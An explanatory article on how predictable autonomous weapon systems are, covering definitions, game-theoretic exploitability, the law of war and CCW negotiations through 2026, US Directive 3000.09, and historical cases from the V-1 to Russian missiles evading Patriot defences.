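# Predictability of Autonomous Systems as a Weakness Enemies Can Exploit

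## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be predictable, and to whom?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Commanders, military lawyers and test engineers want such weapons to behave predictably, because they need some idea of what a weapon will do to plan how to use it or judge whether an attack with it would be lawful. Enemies also want to predict what it will do, because an enemy who can work out how a system will react can avoid it, trigger it at a bad moment or lead it into a trap.

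Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat guards a harbour and always turns toward the nearest object on its radar. Its commander finds this reassuring because the boat will go out to meet whatever approaches, and will not chase a fishing vessel on the horizon while something closer comes in. An enemy who has watched for a few days can predict the boat's behaviour just as accurately, and notices that a cheap motorboat to the east will draw it east and leave the western approach open.

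The definition above is close to the one in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A system does not have to be very sophisticated to meet it. The report cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 49 such systems, including air defences, systems that shield tanks from incoming missiles, and some loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target. Most ran on simple hand-written rules. For example, a typical air defence system fires if an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and along a certain trajectory.

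AI researchers call a rule like that, which chooses an agent's action from what it observes, a policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input and internal state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. The patrol boat's policy is deterministic. It would be stochastic if, at each decision, the boat independently had an 80% chance of turning toward the nearest contact and otherwise held its course.

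### Who is predicting, what, and from what knowledge

How predictable a system is depends on who is predicting, what they are trying to foresee and what information they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability in terms of how far someone can anticipate a chosen indicator in a specific context of use. For weapons, two kinds of indicator matter most. Outcome predictability is how well someone can foresee the effects of using a system, such as what it will hit and where. Tactical predictability is how well someone can foresee the system's individual moves, such as its route, timing and choice of manoeuvre.

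People can predict what a system will end up doing without being able to predict how it will get there. The ICRC compares a system that has learned by trial and error to a drop of water landing on top of an unfamiliar mountain. Anyone can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or when it will arrive. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes the same observation about intelligent systems in general, whose overall behaviour people can typically predict without knowing the intermediate steps. Whether designers can produce this combination on purpose is a separate question.

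The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. A landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because it explodes whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Similarly, the user of a loitering weapon that dives on any radar with a particular signature does not know which radar it will strike, where it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable in the broad sense, because the environment triggers them at a time and place unknown to the user.

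The people who launch a radar-seeking weapon may not know where it will come down. An enemy crew that knows the weapon's rule can predict this much better, because it can switch on a transmitter in an empty field. Similarly, the commander of the boat in the harbour cannot say where it will be at noon, since that depends on the traffic, but an enemy who supplies the nearest contact can predict its position rather well. The ICRC treats uncertainty about the surroundings mainly as a danger to civilians and a difficulty for the law, but the enemy also faces less of this uncertainty than the user because it can arrange the surroundings.

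People trying to predict a system also differ in what they know about it. A tester may have the code and the test records. A commander usually relies on training and experience, and an enemy mostly on observation unless it has captured a copy. If the system follows hand-written rules, someone with the code can work out its response to any given input. Code helps much less with machine learning, in which a system builds its own model from data, because, as the ICRC points out, the developer does not know what the system has learned. Testers cannot try every input or tell what share of the possible outputs they have seen, so they can only estimate how predictable the system is.

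Observation is the poorest of the three sources for most purposes, but an enemy has an easier job than a tester. The enemy needs only one situation that they can bring about and in which the boat does the same thing each time, whereas the tester has to vouch for the boat in every sea state and traffic pattern.

### Predictability, understandability and reliability

Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have widely treated predictability as vital without settling what it means. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) complained of "significant ambiguity" on the point in *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release announcing a study by Holland Michel. That study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), distinguishes three senses of predictability: whether a system's technical performance matches its past performance, whether someone can anticipate its specific actions,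 and whether someone can anticipate the effects of using it.

The senses of predictability that concern a system's actions and effects correspond to tactical and outcome predictability, respectively. Consistency with past performance matters mostly to testers, and a system can be highly consistent even when its operators can't predict what it will do. For example, a drone that maps tunnels as well as it did in trials will still take turns its operators didn't foresee, because they had no map of the tunnels.

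Understandability, unlike predictability, is the degree to which a given person can understand a given system. Holland Michel wants military AI to have both, so that it does what people expect for reasons they can understand. A sailor who has seen the patrol boat turn toward the nearest contact two hundred times can predict the next turn without knowing how the software works. But this prediction is fragile, because the sailor cannot tell which change in conditions would break the pattern. For this reason, the campaign group Article 36 argued in a 2021 podcast that users who don't sufficiently understand a system also lose predictability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about opaque systems: people can never be completely confident in how they will behave in a particular deployment. Explanations also matter to lawyers, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box,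 and the Black* (2026) begins with the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. An enemy can often do without an explanation, since observations like the sailor's might be enough to predict what the system will do.

Finally, reliability concerns how often a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which drew its terms from a survey of experts, distinguishes it from predictability because failures can themselves be predictable. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) likewise applies predictability to a system's incorrect outcomes as well as its correct ones. If the boat's radar always loses small wooden craft in heavy rain, the boat is predictably unreliable in those conditions. Its commander can keep a crewed launch ready for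 bad weather, but an enemy can also wait for heavy rain to approach in a small wooden boat.

An autonomous system's predictability cannot be expressed as a single score. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) describes predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable, since both depend on the environment and on the capacity of the people involved to understand the system. The description is meant for operators, but it also applies to the enemy, who sees the system from outside and has a different capacity to understand it.

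### Why a deterministic system can still surprise

It is easy to assume that a deterministic system must be predictable and a stochastic one unpredictable. Both halves of that are wrong.

Suppose the patrol boat's software skips any contact the boat has inspected within the past hour. The policy is still deterministic, because the same input and the same internal state always produce the same action. But a watcher on shore sees the boat turn toward a trawler at nine o'clock and pass the same trawler at twenty past. The watcher can't see the memory that explains the difference, so the boat looks erratic. Much of the apparent randomness in computers works this way. A program calculates a series of random-looking choices from a starting number, called the seed. A tester who has the seed, the code and the same inputs can reproduce every choice exactly, but the choices are effectively random to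 anyone without them.

Complexity can also make a system hard to predict. When two contacts are almost equally far away, a few metres of radar error determine which way the boat turns, and nobody can forecast the turn without measuring the distances more precisely than the radar does. Neural networks, whose many numerical settings come from training, have this problem throughout. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in their input may produce chaotic changes in their output. The paper's contrast between such models and "deterministic software" is slightly misleading, because a trained network with fixed settings is normally deterministic too, and will label the same image the same way every time. But its label for one image is a poor guide to its label for a slightly different one.

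The ICRC warns that extra sensors and more complex algorithms make even software with hand-written rules less predictable, and that swarms, in which many systems react to one another, are a particularly serious case. For some programs, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them, a property the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility.

Stochastic systems can be regular in the long run. If the boat is programmed to turn toward the nearest contact four times in five, nobody can be sure what it will do about the next contact. But over a hundred contacts, if each draw is independent, it will turn about 80 times, and almost always between 70 and 90. Both a commander and an enemy can plan on that figure, although the enemy's decoy will now work four times in five instead of every time.

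These examples involve two kinds of uncertainty. The shore watcher's confusion about the trawler is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. Aleatory uncertainty remains even when someone knows the exact odds. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) applies this distinction to users' sense of how well they can predict a system. When the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, most mentioned predictability unprompted. The research measures a feeling, however, and a commander who feels able to predict a system may be wrong about it.

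The source of the randomness also matters. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, objects that generative AI can bring "uncontrolled non-determinism" into weapons, where precision and predictability are critical. The objection applies most strongly to randomness that nobody chose. A designer who sets the boat's odds at four in five can tell the commander that figure, but nobody sets the odds that a generative model will report a vessel that is not there.

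### What a regularity is worth to an opponent

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers a way to measure how much an opponent can gain from a regularity. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities, and a best response is the strategy that does best against a known opponent strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent gains by playing the best response to it than it could gain against optimal play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can be scored as 1, a loss as -1 and a draw as 0. An opponent then gains nothing on average against optimal play, so a strategy's exploitability is the best responder's average gain per game.

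| Player's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent's average gain from always playing rock | From always playing paper | From always playing scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | -0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who always throws rock loses 1 point per game to an opponent who always throws paper. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is harder to predict. But the same opponent wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, so this player still loses 0.25 points per game on average. The opponent doesn't need to predict any single throw, only to know that the player favors rock.

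If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the opponent gains on average *s* − *p* with rock, *r* − *s* with paper and *p* − *r* with scissors. These three gains add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent can choose that throw. They are all zero only when the three probabilities are equal. A player who throws each equally often therefore breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. This holds even against someone who always throws rock, whom the player could have beaten every time with paper.

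A player who uses each move equally often can still be predictable if the moves follow a pattern. Someone who throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time, as in the uniform mix. An opponent who only counts throws will find no bias, but one who notices the rotation can win every game.

Guarding a harbour is more complicated because some targets are worth more than others, so the best mix of patrols is seldom even. A defender with one boat and two channels may lose something even with optimal play, so exploitability counts only losses beyond those expected under optimal play. The measure also assumes that the opponent fully knows the defender's strategy, but a real enemy would have to learn it and might learn only part of it.

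Still, commanders have to expect enemies to try to fool the system. The ICRC thinks that a user in armed conflict could assume such attempts will be constant and deliberate. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, likewise expect an intelligent adversary facing an AI-enabled force to change the conditions of the fight, avoiding what the AI does well and exploiting what it does badly. In the harbour example, that adversary sends the motorboat east. The navy could prevent this by making the patrol boat's behaviour less regular, but the commander was relying on that regularity to know that the boat would meet whatever came in.

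## What do the law of war and military policy require?

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the main rules on attacks, does not mention predictability. The requirement follows from duties that people can carry out only if they can foresee something about the weapon they are using. The duty determines how much they must foresee and whether that includes the weapon's individual moves.

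### What the treaty articles require people to foresee

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually apply this test to the weapon's expected use, because someone could misuse almost any weapon.

The reviewer works long before any attack and does not know where the weapon will go. The reviewer therefore needs a forecast of what the weapon will hit, and roughly how often it will make mistakes, in given conditions and against given targets. Suppose the navy mounts a gun on a harbour patrol boat and lets the boat choose its own targets. The reviewer would want to know how often the boat would fire on a fishing vessel in fog or heavy traffic, but would not need to know its route on a given night.

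The forecast should also cover deception, since a weapon's expected use includes facing enemy attempts to fool it. A reviewer who has only seen results from trials in which nobody tried to deceive the boat cannot say what it would do to a fishing vessel on which someone had hidden a military transmitter.

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. A contagious disease is the textbook example of the last kind, because an attacker may know exactly whom it will infect first and still have no way to stop it spreading.

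To comply with the law of war, a commander has to foresee the outer bounds of a weapon's effects, which is easier than foreseeing the exact effects. For example, a loitering weapon might be able to strike only within a stretch of open sea that contains six enemy warships and nothing else. Nobody knows which ship it will hit, but every ship it could hit is a military objective. If a ferry sails into the area, the same uncertainty could make the attack unlawful, unless the weapon can reliably distinguish a ferry from a warship.

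Article 57, on precautions, is more demanding because it applies to each attack. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. To judge this, they need to estimate the harm and the advantage for the specific place and time of the attack.

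Suppose a weapon is equally likely to attack either of two radars. One stands alone on a hill, and a strike on it would harm no civilians. The other is next to an apartment block, and a strike there would kill about 20 residents. The average of 10 deaths is a poor guide here, because the protocol contains no formula for combining probabilities, and a commander who could not lawfully order a strike on the second radar can hardly make that strike acceptable by leaving the choice to a weapon. So the commander has to know every target the weapon might choose and the likely harm at each one. The weapon's direction of approach matters only if it changes the harm.

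Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a weapon chooses when to strike, either someone has to monitor it closely enough to intervene, or the user has to limit its area and running time so that the situation is unlikely to change before it strikes.

### The Geneva text on anticipated effects

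Diplomats have spent years trying to spell out what these duties mean for autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiaries. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, drafted what its mandate called "elements of an instrument".

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Article 51(4) refers only to limiting effects, but the draft, read literally, would require a user to be able to anticipate them as well. The weapon among the six warships might then fail the test if anticipating its effects means naming the ship it will hit. It would probably pass, however, because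 the draft refers to what the law already requires, and under existing law it should be enough to know that every possible target is a warship.

The draft also says states should keep a weapon's effects within bounds by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Every autonomous weapon leaves its user with some uncertainty about its effects, so a ban on any such uncertainty would cover the whole category. The limits instead let people reduce the uncertainty enough to judge the attack. None of these measures would fix a weapon's route or its sequence of manoeuvres.

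The December draft did not contain a separate requirement of predictability. According to Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on disarmament talks, some participants in consultations before the March 2026 session objected that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. The July 2026 draft restored the three terms and also included explainability.

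The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records Pakistan's delegate explaining why four properties matter. Someone has to judge in advance whether using a system would be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and their judgement holds only if the system consistently behaves as they expected (reliability). Traceability and explainability later help investigators work out what happened and who was accountable.

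The diplomats also had to settle what should be predictable. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 2 September that the earlier wording had omitted the need for a system's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. His revision covered both.

"Operation" could be read narrowly or broadly. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring that the functions by which a system identifies, selects and engages targets be adequately predictable. A patrol boat could meet that standard if its commander knew which vessels it would treat as hostile, even if nobody could predict its next turn. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed a broader definition that covered a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. A boat's choice of route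 is surely behaviour, so this definition would cover tactical predictability unless the drafters narrowed it.

### The ICRC's case and the objections to it

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the fullest argument for keeping both provisions. The ICRC sees the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and the requirement of predictability, as ways to apply the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also argues that human control means little if the controller can't predict which targets a system will identify and engage.

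The ICRC also wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, a restriction the July draft had dropped. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but by the afternoon it may be carrying schoolchildren. A tank is much less likely to change status between the weapon's activation and its strike. The restriction would make the weapon's effects easier to foresee without making the weapon more predictable.

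Switzerland's delegate asked how a state can comply with the law if it cannot predict the effects of the systems it wants to use, for instance to assess collateral damage. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate called the predictability clause common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable system anyway.

The United States objected to both provisions. Its delegate said the proposed ban was unclear and duplicated another paragraph. The United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but did not support a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions already covered. The delegate also argued that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. The United States proposed testing the reliability of a system's targeting functions instead, and by 3 September it preferred to delete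 the predictability clause.

The American objection has some merit. The treaty duties concern attacks, and a commander who sends a weapon into an area containing only enemy warships can comply while knowing rather little about how it chooses among them. But this only partly answers the Swiss question, because most areas contain civilians, and there the commander cannot estimate the harm without some idea of what the weapon will attack. Knowing how reliable the weapon is does not fully replace that knowledge. A system that picks the wrong target once in a thousand engagements may be very reliable, but the commander still needs to know whether that error is likely in the planned attack, for example one near a hospital.

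Russia's delegate objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Russia is also sceptical of new rules in general. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a later meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Israel supported the American proposal to delete the clause and objected particularly to "traceable".

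Other states accepted the idea but wanted a qualifier. Türkiye's delegate argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and Australia and Singapore supported "adequately" or similar wording. Pakistan, among the strongest defenders of the clause, said that it was not seeking absolute predictability either. The states therefore disagreed about how much predictability is enough and whether a text should require it separately. None of these delegations proposed a figure, and it is hard to see how they could have, since uncertainty that is tolerable in mid-ocean might be unacceptable in a port.

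In den Bosch's revised draft of 3 September kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but removed "explainable", which Chile, Peru and several others regretted. The disagreement was still unresolved that afternoon, so he put the clause aside for further work.

The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to In den Bosch's later summary, the report includes a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His summary does not show whether the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, or the word "predictable", remained after the last day of bargaining, so the July wording may not match what states agreed. Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and of fundamental changes that a few delegations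 had introduced at the last minute.

Even the agreed text did not create new law. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. Türkiye had objected to wording on legal reviews that came from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because it is not a party to the protocol.

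### The November 2026 Review Conference

The states that wanted a treaty hoped to turn these elements into one at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference also works by consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations on its own.

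Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The final dispute was over the word "negotiate". Russia refused to accept it in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the parties settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

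The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. For at least two more years, binding requirements will have to come from the existing law of war and from whatever each state imposes on its own forces.

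### US Directive 3000.09

The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that its forces must distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive civilian harm. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

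The directive requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. The department's own people must therefore be able to anticipate what the weapon will do, and it must keep meeting their expectations while an enemy studies it and adjusts.

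What this requires of the patrol boat depends on what the navy anticipated. If the navy expected the boat to turn toward the nearest contact, a boat that follows a decoy east has functioned as anticipated, even though the enemy has reached the harbour. If the navy expected the boat to intercept whatever came through the channels, the decoy has made it fail. The second reading fits the directive better, since a test against adaptive adversaries would add little if the boat only had to follow its rule. It also fits the directive's definition of failure, which includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", because the boat did what it was designed to do but not what the navy intended. The definition lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes of failure.

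Still, the directive protects against some tricks better than others. It describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, such as a ferry that an enemy tricks the boat into shelling. If the enemy only draws the boat away, no engagement occurs, and the directive covers the failure only through its reference to mission objectives.

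The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Like the Geneva drafts, this rule limits where and when force may be used but does not specify the weapon's path within those limits.

Two other design requirements are that the system's technology and data sources be transparent to, and explainable by, "relevant personnel", and that its hardware and software have appropriate protection against tampering and cyberattack. The department evidently wants its own staff, but not the enemy, to understand the weapon. Anti-tamper devices may frustrate an enemy who captures a boat and tries to extract its software, but they do not prevent an enemy on shore from learning the boat's behavior by watching which way it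 turns.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review at each stage. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior officials' approval when there is an urgent military need. A modified version of a weapon needs new approval if, among other things, the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy have changed substantially.

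However, the department exempts some defensive systems from senior approval. These include weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only materiel, such as missiles and vehicles. The exemption is reasonable because these systems have to react quickly and are less likely to endanger civilians. But an enemy can repeatedly probe a fixed defence, and the most senior officials don't have to review how it would cope. The testing requirements still apply, including the one about adaptive adversaries.

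The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. If the patrol boat carries no weapon and only reports what it finds, the directive does not require anyone to test it against decoys, even though luring it away would still leave the harbour unguarded.

### Foreseeable effects or foreseeable moves?

All of these rules require people to foresee a weapon's effects, at least well enough to set bounds on them and estimate the harm to civilians, but none clearly requires a commander to know which way a weapon will turn next. The language on predictable "operation" in the Geneva drafts comes closest to such a requirement, but the ICRC's description of predictable operation concerns how a system chooses and attacks targets.

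The timing, route and direction of an attack matter legally when they change its effects. Bombing an arms factory at two in the afternoon may kill hundreds of workers who would have been at home at two in the morning, so a commander cannot treat the timing as purely tactical. The route matters if a damaged drone might crash on a town, and the direction of fire matters if a missed shot would land in a market. In open sea with no civilians nearby, the same choices may have no legal significance. A designer therefore cannot permanently sort a system's decisions into those that must be predictable and those that may vary, because the sorting depends on the surroundings.

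The rules are clearer about who must foresee the effects. The December 2025 draft would require the effects of autonomous systems to be adequately anticipated and controlled "by those responsible for their use". It encourages states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and taking national security into account. Nothing in it would oblige a state to let its enemy predict anything. The closest obligation in the protocol itself is in Article 57, which requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians. That duty does not apply when circumstances do not permit a warning, and militaries take this exception to include attacks that depend on surprise.

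The law also lets both sides deceive each other. Article 37 of the protocol bans perfidy, such as posing as civilians to kill, but expressly permits ruses of war, including decoys, camouflage and misinformation. An enemy may lawfully send an empty motorboat to draw the patrol boat east, and the navy may vary the patrol boat's movements so that the trick stops working.

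## How have enemies exploited predictable defences and routines?

The decoy motorboat works because the enemy knows what the patrol boat will do when something comes near. Soldiers and airmen have long used similar tricks, mostly against people following a routine and sometimes against machines. They can aim where they expect a target to be, provoke a predictable response, keep their actions too small to trigger a response, or send more threats than a fixed rule for assigning weapons can handle. Predictability was rarely the victim's only problem, though. The records also describe poor intelligence, too few weapons and bad luck.

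### Aiming at where the target will be

An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where the target will be when the shell arrives. The V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London from June 1944, cruised at 400 miles per hour (about 180 metres per second), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a shell took ten seconds to arrive, the gunner had to aim 1.8 kilometres ahead of the bomb. A pilot who began a fairly gentle turn as the gun fired, accelerating sideways at 1 g, would be about 490 metres off the expected path by the time the shell arrived. The V-1 could not evade fire this way. According to the history site Lone Sentry, its launch crew could preset one turn of about 40 degrees early in the flight, after which a compass and gyroscope kept it on a straight line at a chosen height.

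The British could learn this by watching the bombs arrive, but at first it didn't help their gunners much. In the early weeks the gunners shot down only one V-1 in six, firing an average of 2,500 shells for each one they hit, according to The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101*. Fighters did better. According to the enthusiast site hawkertempest.se, 2,578 V-1s had reached England by 15 July, and the defences had destroyed 1,241 of them.

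British commanders then moved the guns to the coast. Their crews received American radars that helped calculate where to aim, and shells that exploded when they came near a target. The military history site Weapons and Warfare adds that Allied bombing had left the Germans unable to jam the gun radars. The V-1's straight flight made the new equipment very effective, because the aiming calculations assumed that the target would fly straight. Launch crews could do little about this, since they couldn't control the bomb once it was on course. The straight flight can't explain why the guns did better in August than in June, because the V-1 flew just as straight in both months.

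The crews of the American bombers that attacked Hanoi in December 1972 could have flown differently. *Patterns and Predictability*, by Drenkowski and Grau, lists the official losses of B-52 heavy bombers night by night. Drenkowski had flown B-52s in the war.

| Nights in December 1972 | B-52s sent | Targets and routes | B-52s lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 | 129 | Hanoi, in a single line | 3 |
| 19–20 | 93 | Hanoi, same route, heights and times | 0 |
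| 20–21 | 72 | Hanoi, same again | 6 |
| 21–22 | 30 | Hanoi, same way in, new way out | 2 |
| 22–25 (three nights) | 90 | Haiphong and other less defended areas | 0 |
| 26–27 | 120 | Hanoi and two other cities, by several routes | 2 |
| 27–28 | 60 | Hanoi and the area to its north, by several routes | 2 |
| 28–29 | 60 | Hanoi | 0 |
| 29–30 | 60 | Away from Hanoi | 0 |

According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*, the planners chose the single line to avoid collisions in the dark. HistoryNet describes a briefing at which crews heard that the common routes and heights were "for ease of planning", and one airman retorted that they also made it easy for the enemy to track the bombers and shoot them down. Crews also had to turn sharply after dropping their bombs. Drenkowski and Grau trace this turn to the atomic bomb, whose blast a bomber had to escape. Over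 Hanoi, the turn pointed the bombers' jamming antennas away from the defences they were meant to jam.

North Vietnam had been studying these habits for months. In September its General Staff sent a team to the south of the country to look for weaknesses in the tactics of the B-52s already bombing there. On the first night over Hanoi, HistoryNet reports, the defenders fired along the routes and at the heights that B-52s had used earlier that year. Each later raid confirmed the pattern. The museum says missile crews fired unguided missiles where they expected the bombers to be. In reports translated by Drenkowski and Grau, Soviet advisers describe a less extreme method, in which a crew switched its radar on for a few seconds before launch and again shortly before impact. Leaving the radar on could attract an American missile, and a crew that knew the bombers' route could presumably manage with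 less use of it.

After the Christmas pause, the Air Force moved most of the planning from its headquarters in Omaha to commanders on Guam, who varied the bombers' routes, heights and spacing. The Air Force lost 1.7% of the bombers it sent on the three raids on the Hanoi area after Christmas, down from 3.4% on the first four raids on Hanoi.

Several other things changed along with the routes, which weakens this as evidence for varying them. The bombers on 26 December all attacked within 15 minutes, which gave missile crews less time to fire, and from the next night the Air Force also bombed missile sites. On the second night, the bombers had repeated the first night's route and all came back. The Soviet advisers attributed the missile crews' later successes to practice. By their count, the crews used more than 19 missiles for each bomber they shot down in the first two days and 6.6 afterwards.

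The number of B-52s lost is disputed. According to the Soviet account, missile crews shot down six on 26 December, while the Air Force admits to two. If the Soviet figure is right, the new routes hardly helped. Drenkowski and Grau think the campaign's true total was between 22 and 27, not the official 15. They also raise the possibility that spies or leaks warned Hanoi, and a Soviet trawler off Guam probably reported the take-offs. The defenders could have learned from such warnings when to expect the bombers, but they still learned where to aim from the bombers' habits.

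It is harder to say how much predictability contributed to the loss of an F-117, an American stealth aircraft, over Serbia in 1999. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002) reports that F-117s had flown roughly the same routes from Italy four nights running because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia. Spotters in Italy could report a take-off, and Serbian crews could watch the likely approach with low-frequency radars, which sometimes detect a stealth aircraft from the side or below. According to The National Interest, such radars are too imprecise to guide a missile, so knowing where to look would have helped a great deal.

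But Lambeth also lists mistakes that had nothing to do with routes. American intelligence had lost track of several missile batteries, the jamming aircraft was 80 to 100 miles away, and commanders had recalled the fighters that might have deterred the battery from switching on its radar. Press accounts of the Air Force's inquiry described a lucky combination of Serbian improvisation and fast learning. Andrew (2009), in *Revisiting the Lessons of Operation Allied Force*, calls complacency the biggest cause, which could cover both the routes and the missing escort. The Air Force did not publish its findings, so outsiders can't easily tell what it changed. Serbian missiles damaged a second F-117 but shot down no others.

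### Missiles that no longer fly predictably

In Ukraine, Russia has tried to make its ballistic missiles less predictable. The American-made Patriot is Ukraine's only system that can reliably stop them. Its software calculates where an incoming missile will be and sends an interceptor there. In May 2025 the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, quoted in TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, said that manoeuvring in flight makes this point harder to predict. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later agreed that such manoeuvres were causing problems, and an official report cited an attack on 28 June in which Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles.

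The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, describes missiles that veer off course or dive steeply near the target. An interceptor can correct its own course, but a turn in the last few seconds leaves it little time to do so. According to Army Recognition's *Russia upgrades Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to surpass Ukraine's Patriot defense success*, the *Financial Times* found that the share of ballistic missiles Ukraine intercepted fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September.

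*Iskander*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, urges caution about such percentages. Between June and September 2025, Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 ballistic missiles, also about 37%. But it made 52 of those interceptions in six engagements, and in 36 of the 50 attacks it intercepted nothing. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many of the targets may have had none nearby. A monthly rate can therefore drop because Russia has changed targets. Still, RUSI finds a downward trend even around cities known to have Patriots.

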